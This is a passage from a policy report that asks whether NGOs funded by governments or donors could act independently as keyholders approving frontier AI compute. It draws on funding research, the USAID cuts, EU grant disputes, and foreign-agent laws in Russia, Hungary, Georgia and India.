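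They think fear of losing grants explains this better than NGOs' own choices do, because an NGO's field of work mattered less than its funding. But they compared different NGOs rather than following the same ones over time, so the explanation could instead be that groups that dislike lobbying seek more grants. The register also covers only lobbying of EU institutions. An NGO funded by Berlin may do most of its lobbying there, and the register would miss it.

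But American research suggests that government funding doesn't make nonprofits less politically active. Chaves and colleagues studied a national sample of religious congregations and a sample of Minneapolis–St. Paul nonprofits tracked over time. In both, government funding was either unrelated to political activity or associated with more of it. *Fear the Government?* (2016), which combined 38 studies, found a slight positive link between government funding and advocacy. *Between Decorporatization and Contract-Based Governance* (2026), which used Norwegian surveys from 1983 and 2013, found that organisations that got a larger share of their money from the state were more likely to have regular contact with parliament, the cabinet or ministries. One likely reason is that grants pay for staff who have time to follow policy.

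These results are less reassuring for a key body than they seem, because most of this research measures how politically active an NGO is, not whether it opposes its funder. An NGO that visits a ministry every month may be asking for a bigger grant. Chaves and colleagues also left out organisations whose main purpose is political, which would exclude many AI campaign groups. Carré, Oosterlynck and colleagues cite evidence in *Advocacy on a Tightrope* that nonprofits that depend more on public money tend to prefer cooperative tactics to confrontational ones. Refusing to sign is among the most confrontational things an NGO can do, so a grant could make a keyholder better at understanding a request but less willing to refuse it.

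Research hasn't established what percentage of government funding makes an NGO dependent. Some earlier studies suggested that NGOs change once governments provide half their money. Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire looked for such a threshold but didn't find one. They cite an Israeli-led study that found less political activity even below 50 per cent.

### What the closure of USAID did to NGOs that relied on it

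In early 2025 the US administration froze foreign aid. It then ended more than 7,000 awards and contracts, including over 80 per cent of USAID's programmes, according to International IDEA and the Global Democracy Coalition's *Survey on Impact of US Foreign Assistance Cuts on DRG Programming* (2025). By 1 July USAID no longer existed. Down To Earth's *International aid groups are dealing with the pain of slashed USAID funding* reports that American foreign aid fell from $68 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025.

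Many NGOs relied mainly on government funding. Nearly half of the organisations surveyed for Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) had received at least 50 per cent of their budgets from the United States. IFES's *Assessing the Impact of Foreign Aid Rollbacks on Civil Society* found that 84 per cent of the groups it surveyed lost funding in 2025 because of cuts by the US or other governments. SWP's *Debating Trump 2.0 and Implications for Africa* cites another survey in which roughly a third of organisations said they were at risk of closing. These surveys probably overstate the damage across all NGOs, since groups that have just lost a grant have more reason to respond.

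The percentage of its budget that an NGO gets from government can understate how dependent it is. Search for Common Ground, a conflict-resolution group, lost $23 million overnight, or 40 per cent of its funding, according to Eco-Business' *How international aid groups are dealing with the pain*. World Vision, a Christian aid organisation, lost only 10 per cent of its budget but laid off as many as 3,000 people. A director who knew that refusing to sign would put 3,000 colleagues out of work would feel some pressure to sign, even with 90 per cent of the budget safe.

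The United States ended thousands of awards at once, so an NGO could lose its funding without having displeased its funder. An empty keyholder seat counts as a refusal. If three NGO keyholders had to close because one aid agency did, only four would remain, and a 5-of-7 rule would block every request. Some NGOs would try to continue with volunteers, as 40 per cent of Ukrainian groups planned to do in REACH's *The impacts of sudden decreased funding on Ukrainian CSOs* (2025), but volunteers would struggle to review a frontier training run in their spare time.

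### The dispute over EU grants

The European Union has had a different argument, about whether it was paying NGOs to lobby it. Its LIFE programme for the environment gives some NGOs operating grants, which cover general running costs. Each NGO proposes its own work programme, and the European Commission attaches it to the grant agreement. Some of these work programmes included meetings with members of the European Parliament and senior Commission officials.

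In May 2024 the Commission told its staff that agreements with such detailed lobbying plans could harm the EU's reputation, even if they were legal. The EEB, a network of environmental groups that receives one of these grants, replies that the Commission never instructed anyone to lobby (EEB 2025). In June 2025 the European Parliament set up a working group to investigate how the Commission had financed NGOs, and in May 2026 it extended the group's work, according to European Movement Ireland's *Civic space under attack in the European Parliament*.

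Even if the NGOs wrote their plans entirely themselves, an applicant that now wants a grant has a reason to propose something blander. A parliament could put the same pressure on a keyholder with such a grant if it disliked the keyholder's votes.

The European Court of Auditors' *Transparency of EU funding granted to NGOs* (2025) examined whether the EU knew which of its grantees were NGOs. Since 2024, EU law has defined an NGO as a voluntary, non-profit organisation that is independent from government and is not a political party or trade union. But the Commission relies on organisations to declare themselves NGOs. It checks that they are private and non-profit, and treats any that are not public bodies as independent from government, without checking whether government representatives control their boards.

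The auditors took a random sample of 30 organisations that the Commission funded directly and recorded as NGOs. Eight had the wrong label:

- three included organisations that depended on government;
- one served its members' commercial interests;
- three told the auditors that they did not consider themselves NGOs;
- one had registered elsewhere as something other than an NGO.

One of the eight was a national research institute for energy and the bioeconomy. It was legally a private, non-profit company and had declared itself an NGO, but the state guaranteed its finances and its highest governing body consisted entirely of state representatives. A key body that accepted such a declaration would have given a government a second key, a mistake it could have avoided by reading a list of the governing body's members.

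NGO groups object to how critics have used the report. Civil Society Europe (2025) stresses that the auditors found no misuse of funds, and Engelbrecht-Bogdanov argues in *Setting the record straight* (2025) that most of the audit's questions apply equally to companies and consultancies. Both points are fair. The audit showed that the EU's label is unreliable but did not show that the money corrupted anyone.

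The Commission only partly accepted the auditors' advice to clarify what independence from government means. In its reply (European Commission, 2025), it said that NGO status rarely affects who can get a grant and that more paperwork would burden applicants. A body holding keys over frontier AI compute could not make the same argument, because independence would be the reason for giving an NGO a seat.

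### What existing limits measure

No existing funding rule was designed for keyholders, and some would give a key body the wrong answer.

The **US public support test** separates public charities from private foundations, which face stricter tax rules. A charity normally passes if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the general public or from government. Gifts from one private donor count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the total, but government grants count in full. The test therefore measures dependence on a few private donors but not on government, and an NGO that got all its money from one ministry would pass.

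**Human Rights Watch** refuses government money, direct or indirect. **Amnesty International** refuses it for research and campaigning, but has accepted some for human rights education. A ban on government money removes a government's power to cut off a grant, but on its own it would still let one billionaire provide 90 per cent of the budget.

The **EU Transparency Register** requires groups that do not represent commercial interests to name any contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of their budget. The rule only requires disclosure, so a group can get all its funding from one source and stay on the register.

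**Lithuania** does not count an organisation as an NGO if bodies that are not NGOs hold more than 30 per cent of the votes in its general assembly. **Greece** bars public-sector bodies from an NGO's management and general meetings. Both rules limit control rather than funding, so a ministry with no votes could still pay most of an NGO's costs.

### Tracing money to its source

A key body could set its own limit, such as barring any funder from providing more than 33 per cent of an NGO's income. Suppose an applicant gets 30 per cent from each of two foundations and 40 per cent from small fees paid by thousands of members. It would pass because each foundation is under the limit, even if one donor supplied all the money of both foundations and so indirectly provided 60 per cent of the applicant's income.

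| Source | Share by direct funder | Share by original source |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation A | 30% | |
| Foundation B | 30% | |
| Donor behind both foundations | | 60% |
| Members, all together | 40% | 40% |
| **Largest single source** | **30%: passes** | **60%: fails** |

The NGO would also pass the American test. The members' 40 per cent is already above the one-third threshold, and the two foundations' gifts would add at most 2 per cent each, for a total of up to 44 per cent.

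The key body traces the money by multiplying each foundation's share of the NGO's income by the donor's share of that foundation's income, then adding the results. Here that is 30% × 100% + 30% × 100% = 60%. If the donor supplied only half of each foundation's money, the total would be 15% + 15% = 30%, and the NGO would pass. This could be too generous, because a donor who appoints both foundations' boards could still cut off the full 60% of the NGO's income. Each foundation's whole grant should then count as the donor's, as with foundations that AI companies run.

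Public records will not be enough for this work. The EU's database shows only the first recipient of each payment. For two youth and education programmes, it recorded €1.36 billion as going to NGOs between 2021 and 2023. The auditors checked three of the organisations that distributed this money and found that they had passed only 10 per cent of what they received to NGOs. The auditors also note that it is hard to tell who is behind an NGO because NGOs have no owners. They saw no evidence that officials had checked the funding sources of the NGOs in their sample.

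An NGO's funding can be traced, though. Accreditation schemes in Spain verify where NGOs' public and private money comes from. A key body could require every funder above 5 per cent to disclose its own main sources, and trace the money back until it reached a government, a company, a person or a large group of small donors. This would be harder for small NGOs. In the auditors' assessment of how much NGOs published about themselves, those with up to 25 staff averaged 47 points out of 100, against 68 for those with more than 100 staff. The key body should pay for the tracing, or it will favour applicants that can afford accountants.

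An NGO can also get under a limit by increasing its total budget. If a ministry provides €400,000 of a €1 million budget, its share is 40 per cent. A one-off €250,000 project paid for by another funder lowers that share to 32 per cent, although the NGO needs the ministry as much as before. Averaging the share over several years and leaving out one-off projects would make this less effective.

### Who is left after a ban, and where to set the limit

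A ban on money from states, companies and foreign sources would be the simplest rule, but it would exclude most of the field. The EU auditors found funding information for 51 of the 90 organisations in their full sample, and more than 85 per cent of those 51 got most of their money from public sources. Those organisations were nearly all in Europe, where NGOs have more alternatives to public money than in most of the world.

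In many countries NGOs have almost no alternative to government funding. OBCT's *The real problem with 'foreign agent' laws isn't foreign funding* (2026) argues that the deeper threat to civil society is the lack of domestic funding. After the American funding cuts, organisations in Egypt lost 60 to 100 per cent of their budgets and several established NGOs in Vietnam lost 50 to 60 per cent, according to a report on ReliefWeb. Members' fees could not easily fill such gaps. To raise $500,000 a year, an NGO needs 10,000 members who pay $50 each, or 250,000 where people can afford only $2.

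A total ban on government funding would leave mostly large membership groups in rich countries. Those countries' governments are the most likely to hold keys themselves, so the NGO seats would add fewer independent views than they seemed to. People elsewhere could fairly object that they had no say over systems that affect them too.

The ban on foreign money is the easiest part to drop. An Egyptian NGO with grants from ten unrelated foreign foundations may find it easier to refuse a request from the Egyptian government than one that depends on a grant from an Egyptian ministry. The key body should check whether a funder holds a key or wants requests approved, whatever country the funder is in.

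A sensible starting limit would be 10 per cent of income from any one government, counting all its agencies together and tracing the money to its source. This figure is a judgement, since the research offers no threshold. World Vision's layoffs show that losing even 10 per cent can hurt, so the NGO should also hold enough reserves to continue its key work for a year or two without its largest funder. Ten governments could still provide 10 per cent each and might all want the same thing. A second limit, perhaps a third of income from all governments together, would reduce that risk.

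Many good applicants from poorer countries would fail both limits at first. The key body could help them with a common fund that every developer seeking approval would pay into at a fixed rate. An NGO could use this money to replace a government grant before taking its seat. The fund would then become its largest source of income, so the key body would have to guarantee the payments for the NGO's whole term and have no power to cut them after a vote.

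## How did Russia and Hungary use foreign-funding laws against critical organisations?

To find out whether an NGO can refuse, a key body would ask who funds it. The Russian and Hungarian governments asked this too, and they had the power to punish. Russia in 2012 and Hungary in 2017 passed laws requiring NGOs to register and disclose foreign funding, on the grounds that citizens deserved to know about it. Both countries later adopted laws that gave officials much more discretion.

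### Russia's law of 2012

Large protests against election fraud began in Moscow in December 2011. Golos, an NGO that monitored elections partly with American grants, had documented much of the fraud. In July 2012 parliament passed a law on organisations "performing the functions of a foreign agent", which took effect that November. An organisation became a foreign agent if it met two conditions:

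1. It received money or other property from a foreign source. This could be a state, an international body, a foreign citizen, or a Russian company that had itself received the money from abroad. The law set no minimum amount.
2. It took part in "political activity" in Russia, which meant trying to change state policy or to shape public opinion for that purpose.

The law exempted work in fields such as science, health care, nature protection and charity.

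An organisation that met both conditions had to register with the Justice Ministry. It then had to label its publications as the work of a foreign agent, report on its activities twice a year and its spending every quarter, and have an annual audit. If it failed to register, it risked a fine of up to 500,000 roubles (about $16,000 at the time), and its leaders risked up to two years in prison for "malicious" evasion.

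The Russian government had a reasonable argument for part of its law. Voters may want to know when another country is paying for a campaign, and the United States has had a law with a similar name since 1938. Many Russian watchdogs did depend on Western grants, and the law let them keep accepting them. Russia's Constitutional Court accepted this reasoning in April 2014 and held that the "foreign agent" label was not meant to be negative.

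"Foreign agent" suggests a spy in Russian, and almost no organisation signed up. Prosecutors inspected hundreds of NGOs in the spring of 2013. In June 2014 parliament let the ministry add organisations to the register without their consent.

Officials could interpret both conditions very broadly. In April 2013, a Moscow court fined Golos over prize money from a Norwegian human rights group, even though Golos had sent the money back. A higher court later overturned the fine, but by then the ministry had put Golos on the register. The Dynasty Foundation paid for Russian science and popular science books with the fortune of Dmitry Zimin, a Russian telecoms founder. The ministry listed the foundation in 2015, treating Zimin's gifts as foreign because he kept his money in foreign banks, and he closed the foundation that summer.

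Ecodefence, an environmental group in Kaliningrad, campaigned against a nuclear power station. Nature protection was exempt from the definition of political activity, but officials considered it political to oppose a plant that the state was building. In 2016 parliament added opinion polls to the definition. About two weeks before that September's parliamentary election, the justice ministry listed the Levada Centre, Russia's leading independent pollster, as a foreign agent. By the reasoning applied to Ecodefence, an NGO that criticised its government's plans for AI would be engaged in political activity.

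### From foreign money to "foreign influence"

Parliament extended the label to media outlets in 2017 and to individuals and informal groups by the end of 2020. A July 2022 law, which took effect that December, replaced the separate rules with one system and removed the need to prove foreign funding.

Russia's 2022 law defines a foreign agent as anyone who has received foreign support or is otherwise under foreign influence, and who does any of several listed things, such as engaging in political activity, collecting information about the military, or distributing material to the public or helping to create it. Influence can consist of "coercion, persuasion and/or other means". Nobody can prove that no foreigner ever persuaded them of anything, even with bank statements showing that they received no foreign money.

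The Russian government justified its definition of a foreign agent by arguing that foreign states can recruit and direct people without paying them. This is true, but the definition, unlike a control test, can cover an organisation even if no one abroad can give it orders.

The Justice Ministry makes the decision by its own order, without asking a court first, and usually announces new names on a Friday. The person or organisation can appeal, but the duties apply in the meantime. Foreign agents have to label what they publish, including social media posts, and report regularly on their activities and finances. Since 2022 parliament has also added to the list of things they may not do. They may not:

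- hold public office or stand for election;
- teach children;
- receive state grants;
- organise public events;
- carry paid advertising;
- operate the most important parts of the country's critical computer infrastructure.

If the government classed a frontier AI data centre as critical infrastructure, the last ban alone could keep a listed NGO from using a key.

A missing label or a late report leads to a fine. Since October 2025 a second offence within a year can lead to a criminal case, with up to two years in prison. The authorities can also block an organisation's website, and the ministry can ask a court to dissolve the organisation.

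### What the register looks like in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Russia's register of foreign agents had 1,304 people and organisations, 179 of them added since January, according to the Russian news agency АПН's report on the fines, *Штрафы иноагентов выросли* (2026). The Justice Ministry had removed 263 over the years. If the total still counts them, 1,041 remained.

Russia's fines against foreign agents are rising much faster than the number of cases. Меркель (2026) reports in the *Izvestia* article *С начала 2026 года иноагентов в РФ оштрафовали на 14,8 млн рублей* that the regulator Roskomnadzor opened 189 cases against foreign agents between January and September, 7.4 per cent more than a year earlier. Courts fined them 14.8 million roubles, an increase of 72 per cent. The average was about 78,000 roubles per case, up from about 49,000 the year before, although some cases may have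 ended without a fine. The most common offences were missing labels and "propaganda" about LGBT people or changing sex.

The Justice Ministry, whose Russian short name is Минюст России, publishes a few sentences of reasons with each new name. On 4 December 2026 it added three people and a project called Side by Side. Its notice, *О реестре иностранных агентов* (2026), accuses the project of:

- spreading false information about the authorities' decisions and policies;
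- promoting LGBT relationships;
- helping to create and distribute material by other foreign agents;
- distributing material by undesirable organisations, which are on a separate list.

The notice adds that the project's leaders work from abroad. It does not mention foreign money for any of the four. All three people had opposed the war in Ukraine and live outside Russia.

Russia's Ministry of Justice still sometimes cites foreign money when it lists foreign agents. It said that two of the six names it added on 23 October had foreign support or funding. One of the two was the International Union of German Culture, an association of non-profit organisations. But the ministry listed another of the six, a political project in Novosibirsk, for reasons that included holding events with foreign agents and receiving publicity from them.

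Most listed foreign agents are Russians, so a Russian organisation can now come under "foreign influence" by working with other Russians. A research group could risk being listed itself by inviting a listed scientist to give a talk. Each listing therefore makes further listings easier to justify.

Removal from the register doesn't always help an organisation. In the December notice the ministry removed the Centre for Gender Studies in Ivanovo because it no longer existed. In November it removed Stanislav Kozlovsky, the former director of Wikimedia.ru, because he no longer showed the "signs" of a foreign agent, according to Москва 24's *Экс-исполнительного директора "Викимедиа.ру" Козловского исключили из реестра иноагентов* (2026). Wikimedia.ru, which supported the Russian Wikipedia, had decided to close in December 2023, when Kozlovsky learned that the ministry was about to list him.

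### The list of undesirable organisations

Russia has had a second, harsher list since 2015. The Prosecutor General, with the Foreign Ministry's agreement, can declare a foreign or international organisation "undesirable" without court approval if it is considered a threat to the constitutional order, defence or security of the state. The Justice Ministry then publishes the organisation's name.

A foreign agent can keep working legally under restrictions. An undesirable organisation must close its Russian offices, banks must refuse its payments, and nobody in Russia may distribute its material. Taking part in its activities can bring a fine the first time and up to four years in prison the second time. Organising its activities can bring up to six years in prison, even without an earlier fine.

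In 2015, the National Endowment for Democracy became the first name on Russia's list of undesirable organisations. The US Congress funds it, so the government could at least point to another state's money. Later additions included Greenpeace International in 2023 and Amnesty International in 2025, by which time the list had more than 200 names. *Минюст РФ внес шесть организаций в список нежелательных* (Филинова, 2026) reports that the Justice Ministry added six more organisations, from Georgia, the United States, Germany and Italy, on 14 August 2026.

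Russia's list of "undesirable" organisations applies to foreign groups, but the people imprisoned under it are mostly Russians. Grigory Melkonyants was co-chair of Golos, an election-monitoring movement that succeeded an earlier association of the same name. Prosecutors said, and Golos denied, that the movement still belonged to a European network of election monitors that Russia had declared undesirable in 2021. In May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Melkonyants to five years in prison. Golos closed two months later because it could no longer protect the people who worked with it.

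Russia's law on undesirable organisations is a particular danger for keyholders. A body that gave keys to NGOs in several countries would itself be an international organisation. If Russia declared that body undesirable, a Russian who kept signing requests could be committing a crime, even if their own NGO had no foreign money and had never been on the foreign-agent register.

### Organisations that closed

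Some organisations closed by court order, while others gave up after the ministry listed them or a court jailed one of their leaders.

| Organisation | Its work | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Dynasty Foundation | Funding science and education | Closed itself in 2015 after the ministry listed it |
| International Memorial | Research on Soviet repression | Supreme Court ordered its closure in December 2021 |
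| Memorial Human Rights Centre | Support for political prisoners and others | Moscow City Court ordered its closure a day later |
| Moscow Helsinki Group | Human rights work since 1976 | Moscow City Court dissolved it in January 2023 |
| Sakharov Centre | Museum and debates on human rights | Moscow City Court dissolved it in August 2023 |
| Golos movement | Election monitoring | Closed itself in July 2025 after its co-chair went to prison |

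International Memorial, which went on to share the 2022 Nobel Peace Prize, was formally charged with repeatedly leaving the foreign-agent label off its material. Prosecutors could have asked for another fine. In his closing speech, one of them also accused Memorial of creating a false image of the Soviet Union as a terrorist state. That accusation was unrelated to labelling, which suggests that the prosecutors objected to Memorial's history of the Soviet period.

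The Moscow Helsinki Group had given up foreign grants after the 2012 law, and the ministry had never listed it as a foreign agent. The authorities used a different rule against it. The group was registered in Moscow, and the ministry complained that its staff had attended events in other regions. The group had done without foreign money, as the law's drafters said they intended, but it ended up in the same position as NGOs that had not.

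### What the European Court of Human Rights decided

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the first version of the Russian law in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* in June 2022. It found that Russia had violated the freedom of association of the 73 applicant NGOs, the earliest of which had applied in 2013.

The Court accepted that making NGO funding more transparent could be a legitimate aim. But people must be able to tell from a law how it will apply to them, and the Court found that neither the "political activity" condition nor the "foreign funding" condition made this possible. Officials had treated almost any public activity as political, even in exempt fields. They could also find "foreign funding" however remote the link to a foreign source, since the law didn't require the money to have any connection with the political activity.

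The Court then considered whether the restrictions were necessary in a democratic society. It found that the label presented the organisations as being under foreign control, although the government had not shown that any funder controlled them. It also found that the extra reports and audits were a heavy burden, that the fines were disproportionate, and that Russia had not given good enough reasons for creating a separate status. The Court rejected the suggestion that NGOs could do without foreign money, because there was too little independent money in Russia to replace it.

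In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia*, decided in October 2024, the Court ruled on 107 joined applications from organisations, media outlets and individuals. By then the law covered far more people, and the Court judged it more harshly. It called the label stigmatising and misleading, and found that the authorities applied it too broadly and unpredictably. They could impose it without showing that anyone abroad controlled the person concerned. The Court found violations of freedom of expression and association. It also found a violation of the right to private life, because the authorities published people's personal details under the law, which also shut them out of some jobs. It concluded that the law's purpose was to punish and intimidate rather than to provide transparency or protect national security.

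Neither judgment helped the applicants much. Russia had left the Council of Europe, the Court's parent organisation, in March 2022, and that June it passed a law against carrying out the Court's later judgments. The Court can rule only on events up to 16 September 2022, so anyone Russia has listed since then cannot challenge the listing there.

### Hungary's law of 2017

Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán passed its law on "organisations supported from abroad" in June 2017. The main condition was a number. An association or foundation that received at least 7.2 million forints (about €23,000) from abroad in a year had to:

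1. report this to a court, which entered it on a public register;
2. describe itself as an "organisation supported from abroad" on its website and in its publications;
3. name each foreign donor that had given at least 500,000 forints that year.

If it refused, a prosecutor could ask a court to fine it and, in the end, to dissolve it.

Hungarian officials had less room for interpretation than Russian ones, because an accountant could check whether an organisation had reached the threshold. Hungary's label was also milder than "foreign agent". The Hungarian government argued that foreign interest groups could use NGOs to influence the country's politics without the public knowing, and that disclosure would help combat money laundering and terrorist financing.

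The exemptions are hard to reconcile with the second argument. Sports clubs and religious organisations did not have to register, although criminals can launder money through them too. At the time, the government was also campaigning against George Soros, the Hungarian-American financier whose foundations supported many of the country's human rights groups. Several of these groups, including the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, publicly refused to register, and the authorities did not dissolve them.

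The European Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice of the European Union over its foreign-funding law. This court rules on EU law and is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg. In June 2020, it found in case C-78/18 that the law broke EU rules on the free movement of capital, because it imposed duties and a label on a Hungarian foundation with money from Vienna but not on one with the same amount from Budapest. The court also found that the law violated the rights to private life, data protection and freedom of association in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

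The Court agreed that transparency could justify some restrictions, because certain NGOs strongly influence public life. But Hungary had applied its rules to every organisation above the threshold, regardless of its influence. It had assumed that foreign money was inherently suspect, and the public label could create distrust of the organisations that carried it. Hungary also had not shown a real and serious threat to public security.

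Hungary's parliament repealed the law in 2021, nearly a year after the judgment and almost four years after passing it. A new law let the State Audit Office inspect larger NGOs wherever their money came from. EUobserver's *The EU Commission has blinked first*, an opinion article, argues that the repealed law and another law against NGOs created fear that remained after the Court ruled against both.

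### The Sovereignty Protection Office

Hungary adopted a law on the protection of national sovereignty on 12 December 2023. Népszava's *Döntött a parlament, megszűnik a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal* (2026) reports that the law created the Sovereignty Protection Office, which began work on 1 February 2024. The law set no funding threshold. The Office was to identify people and organisations whose activities served foreign interests and could influence voters or democratic decisions, particularly if they had foreign support.

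The government could point to a real case of foreign funding before the 2022 election, when a movement led by the opposition's candidate for prime minister took money from Action for Democracy, a US-registered organisation. Hungary already banned foreign funding of parties, but the movement was not formally a party. The 2023 law closed this gap by making it a crime to use foreign money in an election campaign. The Commission objected to the Office but not to rules of this kind.

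The Office could open an investigation on its own initiative and demand any information it wanted, including personal data. It could pass this information to other authorities and publish its conclusions, but it could not fine or close an organisation. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) explains that much of the Office's work was formally non-binding, which made it hard to challenge in court.

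Átlátszó, an investigative news outlet that the Office had accused, sued for damage to its reputation. According to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office*, the Office replied that its reports were opinions, so a court could not examine whether they were true. An organisation therefore could not appeal against a report as an official decision and, if the Office was right, could not challenge its truth in court either. The Budapest Metropolitan Court disagreed with the Office and found it liable in a first-instance judgment.

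The Office also investigated the parties of the opposition coalition and Transparency International Hungary, which campaigns against corruption. Investigating the parties fits the events of 2022. The other two cases are much harder to connect to an election, but both organisations had reported on how the government spent public money. Telex reports that the Office's president, Tamás Lánczi, had edited a magazine that printed a list of supposed Soros agents in 2018. In 2025 the Office had a budget of 6.2 billion forints (about €17 million at the September 2026 exchange rate) and signed a communications contract worth up to 1.2 billion forints.

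An Office like this could seriously harm a keyholder without closing it. It could have demanded the safety tests and model details that a developer had sent to a Hungarian NGO, then forwarded them to another part of the government. The developer would then have had good reason to stop sharing evidence with the NGO, which could not responsibly sign without it.

### The bill of 2025

In May 2025 a member of Orbán's party introduced a bill on the "transparency of public life", which would have brought Hungary much closer to the Russian system. The Office would have proposed organisations for a list, and the government would have added them by decree. An organisation could have been listed if it had any foreign support, including EU grants, and used it to influence public life in a way that officials considered a threat to sovereignty. Such influence could include negative portrayals of certain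 constitutional values, such as national unity or Christian culture.

A listed organisation would have needed the tax authority's permission to accept foreign money. It would also have lost the right to receive 1 per cent of supporters' income tax, an important source of money for Hungarian NGOs. Its Hungarian donors would have had to declare in writing that their gifts did not come from abroad. If it took foreign money without permission, it would have faced a fine of 25 times the amount, and an organisation that could not pay could have been banned from its work.

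Thousands of people protested, and in June the ruling party postponed the vote. The bill had not passed when the party lost power. Human Rights Watch urged the next government to remove it permanently from parliament's agenda.

### The Advocate General's opinion

The Commission had meanwhile brought a case (C-829/24) against the 2023 law before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Before the Court rules, one of its Advocates General may propose a decision, which the judges are free to reject. Juliane Kokott gave her opinion on 12 February 2026, and the Court's *Advocate General Kokott* (2026) summarises it.

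Hungary argued that it alone could decide how to protect its sovereignty, national identity and security, and that the law did not affect EU law. Kokott rejected both arguments because the Office's legally binding demands for information could affect businesses and donors in other EU countries.

She accepted much of the law's stated purpose, since a state may try to prevent lobbying and disinformation on behalf of foreign powers. But in her view, some of the Office's powers went further than this aim could justify. Foreign companies that provided services had to cooperate with its investigations, and the restrictions on work with foreign support limited the free movement of capital. The threat of an accusatory report could lead journalists to censor themselves, and the duty to help identify anonymous sources made this worse. NGOs would find it harder to raise money and do their work. It was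 also unclear whether the Office had to respect the confidentiality between lawyers and their clients, and the law did not set clear enough limits on the Office's use of personal data.

The Court had not ruled by 2 July 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026). Wahl's chronology in *Hungary* (2026), which runs to mid-August, lists no judgment either. Abolishing the Office does not automatically end the case, because the Court normally judges whether a country was breaking EU law at the Commission's final deadline for complying. But the Commission can withdraw the case.

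### An election and a quick abolition

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of 12 April 2026 with 141 of the 199 seats. It had promised to abolish the Office, which went almost silent after the vote. At the end of April, Lánczi claimed that foreign intelligence services had caused Orbán's defeat. Telex reports that he based the claim on a misread quotation from one of its articles.

Parliament abolished the Office on 30 June by 135 votes to 44, with 6 abstentions. The new law describes the Office's real purpose as putting political pressure on citizens, organisations and the media. This is the view of a party that had campaigned against the Office, but the Office's choice of targets and the judgment in the Átlátszó case support it.

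President Tamás Sulyok signed the law the same day, according to *Délelőtt megszavazták, éjjel kihirdették* (Windisch, 2026). It took effect 15 days later, in mid-July. All the Office's open proceedings ended. The Justice Ministry became the Office's legal successor but did not take over its investigations. In September the government asked parliament to move about 2.85 billion forints of the Office's remaining budget to the ministry, according to *Megvan, mit csinál a kormány a megszüntetett Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal milliárdjaival* (Molnár, 2026).

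### Why Hungary's system could be reversed

Both governments described a real concern about foreign influence, and both used their laws mainly against people who examined or criticised them. The main difference was that Russia punished accused organisations more severely. They could lose their right to teach, advertise or hold events, then their legal existence, and their leaders could go to prison. In Hungary, accused organisations could face demands for documents, a hostile report and a publicity campaign, but they kept their staff, bank accounts and registration. Hungary's government tried and failed to get stronger powers in 2025, so its restraint was partly due to public opposition.

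Hungarian organisations could also get help from outside. Because Hungary is in the EU, the European Commission could sue it over the 2017 law, which Hungary eventually repealed after losing the case. Russia could leave the Council of Europe and ignore its court's judgments. But the courts were slow in Hungary's case too. The Court of Justice still hadn't ruled on the Office when parliament abolished it after almost two and a half years.

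The election removed the Office faster, but it required a landslide. The constitution mentioned the Office, so Tisza first had to pass an amendment, which required two-thirds of all members, or 133 votes. It had only eight seats to spare. A new government with an ordinary majority would have had to win votes from the parties that had supported the Office or leave it in place.

Átlátszó and Transparency International Hungary were still operating when the investigations ended, so they could continue their work immediately. A new Russian government could also repeal the foreign-agent law quickly, but to revive Memorial or Golos it would have to find the people who once ran them, some of whom are abroad or in prison, and persuade them to start again.

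## Where else do such laws exist, and can a key body rely on any government's register?

Many other countries have laws like Russia's and Hungary's. *Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries adopted laws restricting foreign money for NGOs between 1993 and 2012. More have done so since. Some governments label an organisation that takes foreign money, while others make it ask permission, tax the money, or cancel the organisation's registration.

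### Georgia: a label, then a permit

Georgia's parliament passed its Law on Transparency of Foreign Influence in spring 2024, a year after protests made the ruling party withdraw a first draft. An NGO or media outlet that gets more than 20 per cent of its yearly income from abroad must register as "serving the interests of a foreign power". An NGO with a budget of $100,000 would get this label if ten unrelated foreign foundations gave it $2,500 each. An organization that refuses to register faces a yearly fine of 25,000 lari (about $9,330), and the Justice Ministry can register it anyway.

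According to Human Rights Watch's *Georgia new laws devastate independent civic groups* (2026), 385 of Georgia's 3,987 active non-commercial organisations had registered by January 2026. Many of the rest have little or no foreign money, so these figures do not show how many refused. But of 136 organisations that jointly challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights, only three registered. By February 2026 the authorities had not fined anyone for refusing.

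Parliament passed harsher laws instead. Violating the Foreign Agents Registration Act of April 2025 carries up to five years in prison. That same month, parliament amended the law on grants to require foreign donors to get government approval before giving money. Since March 2026, anyone who accepts a foreign grant without that approval risks up to six years in prison.

The government told Human Rights Watch that it had received 222 grant applications by June 2026. It had approved 177, rejected ten and not yet decided 35. It approved 95 per cent of the applications it decided, but the undecided ones were worth 44.2 million lari, about 41 per cent of all the money requested, and were on average almost four times as large as the approved ones. A government can stop a grant by leaving the application undecided. The figures also omit donors who gave up on Georgia and groups that never applied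 because they expected a refusal. One of the known refusals was for a British embassy project to pay four Georgian groups to monitor local elections.

Of 114 community organisations active in 2024, only 37 were still operating in 2025. The authorities froze the bank accounts of 12 groups in 2025 as part of a criminal investigation into protests. One of these groups had enough money to operate until the end of 2026 but could not use it. Reserves can therefore protect a keyholder if a donor leaves, but they don't help if a government freezes its account.

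When Georgia's government restricted foreign grants, it set up an agency to fund NGOs from the state budget. In September 2026 Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze announced that the agency would close by the end of the year. *Georgia to Close State Grant Management Agency by Year-End, Kobakhidze Says* (The Messenger, 2026) reports that he called an NGO "an artificial phenomenon" invented for foreign political intervention. *Exile, Expulsion, and an Uncertain Future* (Gvadzabia, 2026) reports that Western foundations are leaving too, and that many blame the new laws. Domestic money was already scarce, so Georgian groups have few other sources of funding.

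### India: a licence for foreign money

An Indian NGO can accept foreign money only if the Home Ministry has given it a certificate, normally valid for five years, or permission for a particular gift. The ministry has cancelled more than 20,000 certificates, many because the organisations had not filed annual returns. An NGO that loses its certificate still exists in law and can spend Indian donations, so the damage depends on how much of its money came from abroad.

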